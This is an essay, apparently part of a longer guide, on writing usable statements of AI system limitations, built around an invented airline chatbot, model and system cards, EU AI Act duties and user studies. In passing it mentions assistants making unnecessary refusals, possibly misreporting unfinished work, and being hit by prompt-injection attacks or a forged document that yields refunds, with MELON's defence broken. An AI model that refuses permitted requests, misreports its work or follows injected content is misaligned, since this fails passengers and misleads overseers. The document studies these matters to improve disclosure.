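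Users need a margin of error for the failure rate and another rate to compare it with. For 16 failures in 100, the 95% Wilson interval is 10% to 24%. The failure rate in English was 6%, and the 95% interval for the difference is about 2 to 18 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The testers have to find out what passengers do with the replies before they can describe the consequence. A wrong fee may only cause an argument at the airport, but a passenger who is given a wrong deadline can miss the chance to change flights for free.

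The advice to users should also be tested. If the airline tells passengers to check fees on the booking page, staff should first confirm that the page is right about the nine questions the assistant got wrong. If the page relies on the same outdated rules as the assistant, checking it would make passengers more confident in a wrong figure.

| Part of the statement | Invented airline's Spanish-language limitation |
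|---|---|
| Condition | The passenger writes in Spanish |
| Failure | Wrong fees or deadlines, misunderstood requests, unnecessary refusals |
| Rate | 16 of 100 conversations (95% interval 10% to 24%), compared with 6% in English |
| Consequence | The passenger may pay the wrong amount or miss a deadline |
| Evidence and date | Random sample from March 2026, marked by bilingual staff |
| Version | Assistant A, with the system prompt and fare database of 1 March |
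| What to do | Check fees and deadlines on the booking page before paying or cancelling, or ask for a Spanish-speaking member of staff |
| Not tested | Messages that mix Spanish and English, and weeks with many cancelled flights |

Passengers need much less detail. When someone starts writing in Spanish, the chat window could show a short notice in Spanish: "About one in six of the Spanish chats we checked went wrong. Check fees and deadlines on your booking page before you pay or cancel." The notice could link to the full statement.

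### What each reader can decide

Compare this with a general warning such as "The system may make mistakes".

| Reader (invented airline) | "The system may make mistakes" | The Spanish-language statement |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Check every reply or trust them all | Check fees and deadlines before paying |
| Telephone manager | No basis for planning | Prepare for about 1,900 failed Spanish conversations a month (1,200 to 2,900) |
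| Engineer | No idea where to start | Look at fare questions in Spanish, then repeat the test |
| Another airline considering the same model | No reason to prefer or avoid it | Test Spanish before using it in Spain or Mexico |

A passenger who checks a Spanish conversation will find a failure about one time in six, compared with one in 17 for English. The statement helps people decide where checking is most useful. It could also lead English speakers to think they needn't check at all, even though more than half of the airline's failures occur in English because it has so many English conversations. Including the 6% failure rate for English reduces that risk.

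The general warning has the advantage of covering failures nobody has discovered, so the airline can keep it and add the specific statement. But the airline shouldn't treat the general warning as a report of its test results. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, make a similar criticism of disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", which give readers no test method or observed failure.

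### When the failure rate is unknown

Testers often learn of a failure before they can measure how often it happens. It is clearer to report what they know and how they learned it than to use words like "rarely" or "occasionally". One reader may take "rarely" to mean one time in 50, and another may take it to mean one time in 50,000.

| What the invented airline knows | Possible wording |
|---|---|
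| Passengers have reported the failure, but nobody has measured it | "Three passengers received the wrong baggage allowance for a trip with a partner airline. We don't yet know how common this is. Please check the partner's website." |
| The testers measured it only on messages they wrote | "The assistant failed on 30 of 50 test messages about bookings that combine an infant, mixed payment and a partner airline. The rate in real conversations may differ." |
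| The testers looked for it and found nothing | "None of 3,000 conversations revealed another passenger's booking. This could still happen in up to one conversation in 1,000." |
| Nobody has tested the condition | "We have not tested the assistant with voice messages." |

The third wording relies on the 3/n rule and its assumptions. The last one describes a gap in the evidence, since the assistant may handle voice messages well. The airline should list such gaps separately from its known limitations. Otherwise, readers may assume that anything not listed as a limitation has passed a test.

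### Documents for different readers

Several formats for documenting limitations have developed, each suited to different readers. For example, a passenger at an airport can't use the same document as an engineer choosing a model.

| Format | Main readers | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developers choosing a model or building on it | Version, intended and unsuitable uses, test data, results by group |
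| System card | Buyers, researchers and regulators | Behaviour of the model with its safeguards and tools, including under attack |
| Evaluation card | People who compare test results | What each score measured, with which prompts and settings, and who ran the test |
| Instructions for use | Organisations that operate the system | Expected accuracy, foreseeable risks, human checks, maintenance |
| Warning in the product | The person using it at that moment | The condition, the likely failure and what to do |

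*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release a one- or two-page record with each trained model. The record includes a list of unsuitable uses, modelled on the warning labels on food and toys. One example is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word), a condition that a developer can check.

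Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for separate groups of people and for combinations of groups. They recount a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of refusing to hire Black women. The company had hired many white women as secretaries and many Black men for its factories. The judges reasoned that because it hired many women and many Black people, it couldn't have discriminated against Black women.

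Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model would also use its card, perhaps to seek a remedy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that model cards may serve practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. For example, the invented airline's passengers are unlikely to look for a model card before asking about a suitcase.

A system card can cover parts of a system that a model card leaves out. Partnership on AI's *3.4.2.3 Evaluation*, part of a guide from a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, recommends documenting system logs, the processing before and after the model, and design choices unrelated to AI. Someone also has to compare what different teams write. In one of the guide's examples, a team writes that the system keeps no logs because it doesn't know that another team's part of the system keeps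 them.

Two similarly named formats concentrate on test results. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) ask developers to list the languages they tested, because a claim that a model supports many languages doesn't show which ones have been tested. Their card also lists each score with its metric and prompting method, and has a separate space for risk assessments by outsiders, with the evaluator's name and a link to the report.

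*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a website that assembles such information automatically from existing sources. The site traces each score to a particular part of a benchmark and a scoring rule. For example, it traces the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to the accuracy on the "advanced-math" part of MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Separate views for researchers and policy readers show the same evidence at different levels of detail.

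Models that anyone can download and modify need another kind of record, because a modified model may inherit faults from earlier ones. Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that lists a model's ancestors, the sources of its safety training and the results of its safety tests. They also recommend keeping the card separate from the acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, and from the licence, which can make those rules legally binding.

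A warning in the product works best if users see it when its condition applies. The hypothetical airline can show the Spanish notice to people who write in Spanish, and the partner-airline notice to people whose booking includes a partner airline. Showing every passenger the full list would bury the one or two items that concern them.

### What the model's maker can't know

The airline's model supplier can't write these statements. It may publish a Spanish score from a general benchmark, but it has never seen the airline's fare rules, refund tool or passengers. It also doesn't know which mistakes are serious. A wrong baggage fee costs a passenger $40, while the same kind of error by a pharmacy's AI assistant could misstate the dose of a medicine.

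The airline's instructions can also change the result. Vladimirova and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, for stereotypes about four groups of people defined by sex and religion. Stereotyped words appeared in more than 5% of outputs for all four groups when they asked the model to continue a story, but for none of the groups when they asked for a personnel memo. A model's maker can publish results for several kinds of prompt, but it can't test the prompts that its customers will write later.

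The maker does know things the airline doesn't, such as which languages were scarce in the training data and how the model performed in thousands of tests. The airline should test for the limitations the maker lists, then publish what it finds in its own system. It also needs to report problems to the maker. If the Spanish failures persist even when the model is given the correct fare rule, the maker's other customers may have the same problem.

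### What EU law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, a system's provider is the company that places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The invented airline is probably both, since it assembled its assistant from a rented model and other parts.

Article 13 in the European Commission's text of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. The instructions must cover the system's performance limits, foreseeable risks, human oversight, expected lifetime, and how often it needs maintenance. They must also describe any changes to the system or its performance that the provider had planned by the time it first assessed the system against the Act.

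*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk systems to declare each system's accuracy and the metric they used. The systems must also be resilient to errors, faults and attacks, including inputs designed to cause a mistake. *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that providers should communicate performance clearly and without misleading statements. Neither text explicitly asks for a margin of error or the date of the test. A provider could therefore declare "92% accuracy" without revealing whether it had checked 50 conversations or 50,000, although Article 13 requires information about the test data "when appropriate".

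Companies that make general-purpose models, which others can adapt to many tasks, have separate duties. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's text, requires them to give companies that build on their models enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations". The minimum contents in the Commission's *Annex XII* include the model's architecture, licence and maximum input size, but no test results or failure rates. A maker that supplied only the listed items might satisfy the annex without meeting the broader duty. The airline should therefore ask for test results in its contract with the supplier instead of relying on the annex.

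The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Steptoe points out that the duties on makers of general-purpose models still apply.

| Duty under the AI Act | Who must inform whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a general-purpose model's capabilities and limitations | Model maker, companies that build on it | In force since 2 August 2025 |
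| Disclose that people are dealing with an AI system | Provider, people who interact with the system | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Supply instructions and declare accuracy, for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | Provider, deployer | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Supply instructions and declare accuracy, for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | Provider, deployer | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

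The duty to disclose limitations is weaker than it may appear from this table. Most makers of open models, whose parameters and licence let anyone use and modify them, don't have to supply the technical documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk". The new rules apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed dates only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

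The amendment also strengthened a duty that will apply when one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider will then have to tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes", unless it had clearly specified that nobody should change the system in that way. The EU has postponed the part of the Act that contains this duty.

Companies preparing for these dates have little official guidance on how to measure and report accuracy. As of October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

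The airline's assistant probably isn't high-risk, because ordinary customer service doesn't involve safety or one of the sensitive uses that the Act lists. The airline must still tell passengers that they are talking to an AI system, which the European Commission lists among the duties that took effect in August. According to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, the notice must be clear and accessible and appear no later than the first interaction. That duty doesn't require the airline to mention the assistant's failure rate in Spanish.

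### A medical device with usable limits

Medical regulators have more experience with this kind of writing. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that checks retinal photographs for eye disease caused by diabetes. According to the agency's announcement, the software detected 87.4% of more-than-mild cases in a study of 900 patients and correctly cleared 89.5% of the other patients.

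The announcement also listed people whom doctors shouldn't screen with the software, including pregnant patients and those who had already had laser treatment on their eyes. A clinic can check both conditions before taking a photograph. The doctor should refer patients with a positive result to an eye specialist, and patients with a negative result should have another screening in 12 months. The software missed about one in eight patients with the disease, and the repeat screening is another chance to detect those cases.

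### Keeping statements up to date

A limitation statement can become wrong when the system changes. When the invented airline replaced assistant A with B, its statement about Spanish conversations still described A. Leaving it unchanged would attribute A's failure rate to B, while deleting it would suggest that B had no such problem. A better notice would be: "Our previous assistant failed in about 16% of Spanish conversations. We have not yet tested the new one in Spanish."

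Each statement needs a named owner with the authority to change it. Partnership on AI also recommends a fallback plan in case that person leaves. Dhar and colleagues want developers to give outsiders a way to challenge a published claim, with a form, a responsible team, and deadlines for replying. At the airline, a group representing Spanish-speaking travellers could use such a form to report that its members are having more trouble than the statement suggests.

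The owner should review the statement whenever the airline changes the model, system prompt, tools or fare rules, or when an audit contradicts the published rate. A deadline also helps, because some changes go unnoticed. Partnership on AI suggests starting an update when a chosen metric reaches a set level or after one year, whichever comes first.

A version history should record what changed, when and on what evidence. If a passenger disputes a fee from April, the airline can then find out which assistant gave the reply and what warning it displayed. Mitchell and colleagues included version numbers in model cards partly so that readers could link known bugs to the right version. Reuel and colleagues' cards have an optional field that shows whether a model or benchmark is maintained, out of use or superseded.

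The airline should remove a limitation only after a retest on new conversations. Suppose engineers add Spanish fare rules to the database and want to drop the warning. Before testing, the owner decides that the whole confidence interval for the Spanish failure rate must be below 10%, roughly the upper end of the range for English. If 7 of 100 new conversations fail, the interval runs from 3% to 14%, so the warning has to stay. If 28 of 400 fail, the rate is still 7%, but the interval runs from 4.9% to 9.9%, which just meets the requirement.

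The regression tests for the old failures should remain in use after the warning has gone.

### Security and trade secrets

Companies sometimes object that publishing a system's weaknesses helps people exploit them. Partnership on AI accepts that publishing evaluation details can make a system easier to manipulate, but adds that some activists use such weaknesses to expose harm to vulnerable groups.

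The strength of this objection depends on the limitation. Disclosing that the assistant misquotes fees more often in Spanish gives Spanish-speaking passengers a reason to check the fees they are quoted, and helps fraudsters little. But if the airline discovered that a certain forged document always produced a refund, publishing the document would help fraudsters without helping honest passengers.

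Tiered disclosure gives each group the details it needs. Passengers would learn that staff check large refunds before paying them. Companies that sell the airline's tickets could see the attack success rate and the testers' budget. Only the engineers, the model's supplier and outside evaluators bound by confidentiality would receive the forged document itself.

The AI Act takes a similar approach to general-purpose models. Companies that build on a model receive information about its limitations, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Authorities can request the full technical documentation, including test results, but must keep it confidential. The public receives a summary of the training content, which doesn't have to mention limitations.

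However, secrecy is only a partial defence, as Nasr and colleagues showed when they broke MELON without knowing its design. The airline should fix the refund fault rather than hope nobody else finds it. Tiered disclosure also lets a company withhold an embarrassing result by calling it a security risk. Outside evaluators who see the full record can check for this, and the company can at least state publicly that it has withheld some results and who has reviewed them.

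Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason not to disclose failures. Mitchell and colleagues didn't intend model cards to force companies to reveal proprietary training methods, and a competitor can't reconstruct a model from its failure rate in Spanish. The more serious commercial worry is that customers will avoid companies that disclose failures. If the invented airline publishes a 16% failure rate while its rivals write only that their assistants "may make mistakes", it may look worse than rivals whose assistants fail more often. One company can't solve that problem by writing a better statement, but requiring all companies to report the same measurements would reduce it.

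## What published documentation contains, and whether it helps users

Most widely used models have a published model card, and many of these cards mention limitations. Researchers have audited thousands of them but have done much less to find out whether reading one helps people make better decisions.

### A heading about limitations

Most audits use cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models that anyone can download. Weixin Liang and colleagues analyzed 32,111 of these cards in a paper published in 2024. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that paper's finding that sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

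In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) looked more closely at 100 cards from the site. For each of 11 topics, they rated a card as giving details, only mentioning the topic, or leaving it out. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, test metrics and computing requirements. About 65% had something on safety tests and about 60% on unsuitable uses. Many cards mentioned limitations, but few described them in depth. The 100 cards used 947 different section names, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. A buyer therefore can't compare cards just by matching headings.

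Counting headings makes documentation look more useful than it is. If the invented airline wrote "Performance may vary by language", its card would have a limitations section, but a Spanish-speaking passenger would not learn which replies to check. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) showed experts a real card that described its training data as "fairly neutral". One expert asked, "what does that mean even?" Another called such ethical statements a "cop-out", because readers learn only that there is some bias somewhere.

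In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) read ten model cards in detail. Earlier studies had praised five of them, and the other five belonged to models that were trending in early 2025. All ten described the quality of the data, training or results. Four of the five praised cards also advised users on how to reduce risks, but apparently none of the cards for trending models did. Ten cards are too few to estimate how common such advice is, but they show that a model can become popular without it.

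### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 criteria for disclosing information about their main models. Two researchers scored each criterion separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

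The average had been 58 the year before, but much of the drop may come from changes to the index. Only nine of the 100 criteria stayed the same, and 55 were new. The researchers also made several criteria stricter so that disclosures would have to be useful, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The set of companies changed too, and only seven submitted reports, compared with 14 in 2024. Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't.

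A company choosing a model can learn more from the individual criteria than from the total:

| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| How well its safety measures work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

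Because no company adequately disclosed the overlap, buyers can't tell how much contamination has raised the capability scores. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability results because these help sales, whereas disclosing risks could expose the companies to lawsuits.

The 2025 edition of the index combined limitations, which had been scored separately, with risks and trustworthiness. Companies met an average of 32% of the criteria in that group. Even a perfect score would show only that a company had published certain information, not that a customer could use it.

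A company can score very differently depending on the criteria. xAI had one of the two lowest scores in the index, but Mamirov and colleagues put it among the best-documented providers, with a score of about 80%. They gave 45% of their points to safety tests and severe risks, while the index gives about a third of its points to data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. They also used language models to find and score public documents. Both results may be right by their own criteria, but a buyer's impression of xAI would depend heavily on which one they saw.

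The documentation for the 50 models they scored also lost 124 of the 200 points available for reporting tests for hallucinations, or invented facts.

### Judging statements in recent system cards

The largest developers publish far more than the typical card on Hugging Face. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns these documents into trading cards, lists OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words, about two hours' reading. Readers can judge whether a particular statement is usable, which length doesn't show, by checking whether it gives a condition, a failure rate, evidence and advice.

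The Astra card reports an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at Gray Swan's prompt-injection attacks succeeds. It includes the first three with this result, but no advice on what a customer should do about the risk. The invented airline would have to choose its own safeguard, perhaps requiring staff to approve any refund that depends on an attached document.

The 0.41% attack success rate quoted for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is harder to use because it could be a percentage of either attempts or scenarios, although it comes with a condition and some evidence.

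A short summary can lose even more. Free Systems' trading card for GPT-6 Astra includes the warning that its business-process tests "still leave substantial work unfinished". That is reasonable for a trading card, but an airline would need to know which processes failed, how often, and whether the model reported that it hadn't finished.

### Companies that build on open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and build a product on it. The maker may never know who these developers are, so the model card may be their main source of information. Chae and colleagues argued in August 2026 that current model cards don't meet these developers' needs.

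One analysis covered the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 376 had fields related to safety. Only 106 referred to an acceptable use policy. Part of the analysis counted safety-related keywords, which can appear in a vague disclaimer as easily as in a test result. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in these keyword counts, so developers can't assume that a popular model is well documented.

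Chae and colleagues criticise missing information about a model's origins as well as generic disclaimers. Developers often train one model on text or feedback from another, and the new model may inherit the older one's faults or its tendency to refuse requests. Suppose the invented airline replaced one open-weight model with another to get rid of a fault. If both had been trained on text or feedback from the same older model, the replacement might have the fault too, and the airline would not find this out from either model's card.

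About 61% of the models had permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which grant broad rights to use and modify the model. A separate policy that forbids certain uses may conflict with such a licence and be impossible to enforce. Alibaba, for example, has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the models' cards and licences don't refer to it.

The survey is good evidence that important information is missing. It doesn't show that developers would act on better cards if they had them. The proposed remedy, a standard safety card, could also end up with the same generic wording, since three-quarters of the existing cards already have safety fields. To avoid this, the template would need to require a test result or an explicit "not tested".

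### Cards written by language models

Hugging Face and similar sites host more than two million models and datasets, many of them from small teams with little time for documentation. A language model could draft a model card with standard headings from a model's files and research paper.

In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) used a language model to write new cards for 48 popular models that already had detailed ones. Two other language models checked each section against the files it cited, and a third settled disagreements. These checks found no errors in 26 of the new cards and an average of 1.4 incorrect sections out of 34 in the other 22.

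About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. Another 23% were claims that the sources didn't support. The rest involved documents that the checkers couldn't verify, sometimes because the researchers had removed a file or because two sources disagreed. Nobody confirmed the verdicts by hand, so the true error rate could be higher or lower.

The omissions are more worrying for users. The caveats section was empty in 12 of the machine-written cards but only 3 of the originals, and the recommendations section was empty in 11 compared with 3. The machine-written cards did slightly better on unsuitable uses, leaving that section blank in 16 cases compared with 19 for the originals. The originals were unusually thorough, so even an incomplete draft might improve on what many models have now.

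The MetaGAI benchmark compares machine-written cards with 2,541 reference cards. Ten language models wrote cards from research papers alone, while the references also drew on code repositories and Hugging Face pages. The most faithful model seldom made unsupported claims but left out 21% of the fields in the reference model cards. Also giving it the repositories and Hugging Face pages barely changed the quality of its cards. On average, the ten models filled in more than 70% of the fields on basic details and performance, but less than half of those on ethical considerations.

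These results have weaknesses. Language models also wrote the reference cards, although people rated a sample of 100. The best-scoring model had helped select the evidence for those references, which may have given it an advantage. The models tested are about a year old, and newer ones may omit less.

A better language model still couldn't report a limitation that nobody had found. It can collect what developers wrote down, but it can't extract from a research paper the fact that an airline's assistant misquotes fees in Spanish. The invented airline could use software to copy the failure rate, sample size, date and version from its test records into a draft. Staff would then describe the condition in words that passengers understand and check that the advice works.

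### Whether readers make better decisions

A complete and accurate model card may still not change what people do. Crisan and colleagues interviewed 20 analysts without formal training in machine learning while they explored two versions of a card. The ordinary version was mostly text, with a box where they could try their own sentences. The interactive version also let them add their own dataset, define subgroups and see the model's results for each, and it alerted them when a subgroup was very small. Eighteen found the interactive card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work.

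This shows what people liked but doesn't show whether they made better decisions. Everyone saw the ordinary card first, so some may have found the interactive one easier because they already knew the model. Four people said that the interactive card's text, visuals and options gave them too much information.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) measured decisions in a controlled experiment with 225 people recruited online. They randomly assigned each person to one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. Each person classified 30 items under one of three conditions. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers and a statement that it was 90% accurate, and the rest saw both of these plus specific warnings on ten items, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

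The researchers had scripted the AI's answers. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items in one difficult group and one of five in another. The warnings appeared on these ten difficult items. Overall, the AI was right on 22 of 30 items, or 73%, so the general claim of 90% accuracy was too optimistic.

| Task | People with warnings, compared with people working alone | Compared with people who saw only the AI's answers and the 90% claim |
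|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | More accurate, by 6 to 22 points | No significant difference overall |
| Satellite images | No significant difference | No significant difference overall |
| Birds | More accurate, by 0 to 16 points | No significant difference overall, but better on woodpeckers |

The best evidence that specific warnings help comes from the experiment's items on two woodpecker species, which the AI usually confused. People who saw the AI's answers without a warning did worse on these items than people working alone, and the warnings prevented this harm. But this was the only one of six groups of difficult items where the warnings significantly improved accuracy compared with showing people the AI's answers alone.

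On the reviews where the AI was right only 20% of the time, the warnings produced no significant improvement. Each review was either real or fake, so people could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite of the AI's answer. A warning to choose the opposite answer might have worked better than one that gave a percentage and left people to work out what to do.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Only about 23 people remained in each group after exclusions, and the differences had margins of error of about eight points. If people's scores vary as much as those margins imply, detecting a five-point improvement with 80% power would take about 80 people per group.

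People may also need practice using warnings. In the reviews task, accuracy among people who saw warnings rose by about 0.6 points with each item they classified. This exploratory result suggests that staff who use the same warnings every day could benefit more than a passenger who sees a warning once.

The warnings did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it, even in the bird task. What people say about a warning is therefore a poor guide to how they will act on it, which is another reason not to rely on the interviews about interactive cards.

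### Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected advice

People who work with an AI can accept its wrong answers or reject its right ones, and a warning can reduce one kind of mistake while increasing the other. Cabrera and colleagues report accuracy for each group of items but don't report the two kinds of mistake separately.

Suppose staff at the invented airline check 100 Spanish replies drafted by assistant A, 84 of which are right. Staff correct any wrong draft they spot, but they introduce an error if they change a right one.

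| Invented check of 100 drafts | General notice | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts accepted | 12 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Right drafts rejected | 0 of 84 | 6 of 84 |
| Correct final replies | 88 | 88 |

The final accuracy is the same, so an experiment that measured only accuracy would show no effect. The airline might still prefer the specific warning if it catches missed deadlines and introduces only small overstatements of a fee.

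### General disclaimers and specific warnings

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes, but neither of these two studies tested one. The general statement in the controlled experiment was a favourable accuracy figure, which may have encouraged people to trust the AI too much. A plain disclaimer might have made them more careful, so the experiment can't show how much better a specific warning would be than a plain disclaimer.

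There are also reasons to limit the number of warnings. Cabrera and colleagues cite research in which people who saw more details about a model became worse at detecting its errors, and other work showing that people start to ignore constant alerts. They recommend short warnings about failures that are common or serious, with enough information for people to act on. This supports showing the Spanish notice only to people who write in Spanish. It also means adding pages to a system card could make it less useful to some readers.

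A warning that works may still have only a small effect on a whole service. A third of the items in the experiment carried warnings, but only 12% of the invented airline's conversations are in Spanish. If a warning raised the share of correct outcomes in those conversations by ten percentage points, the overall share would rise by only 1.2 points, though that would still mean about 1,200 more correct outcomes a month.

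The airline can test the wording by randomly showing Spanish-speaking passengers either the general notice or the specific one. A program could find replies that quoted a wrong fee by comparing them with the fare rules. The testers would then measure how many passengers noticed the error before paying, and how many who were quoted a correct fee contacted staff about it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 40% in the share of errors noticed, they would need about 150 wrong fees in each group.
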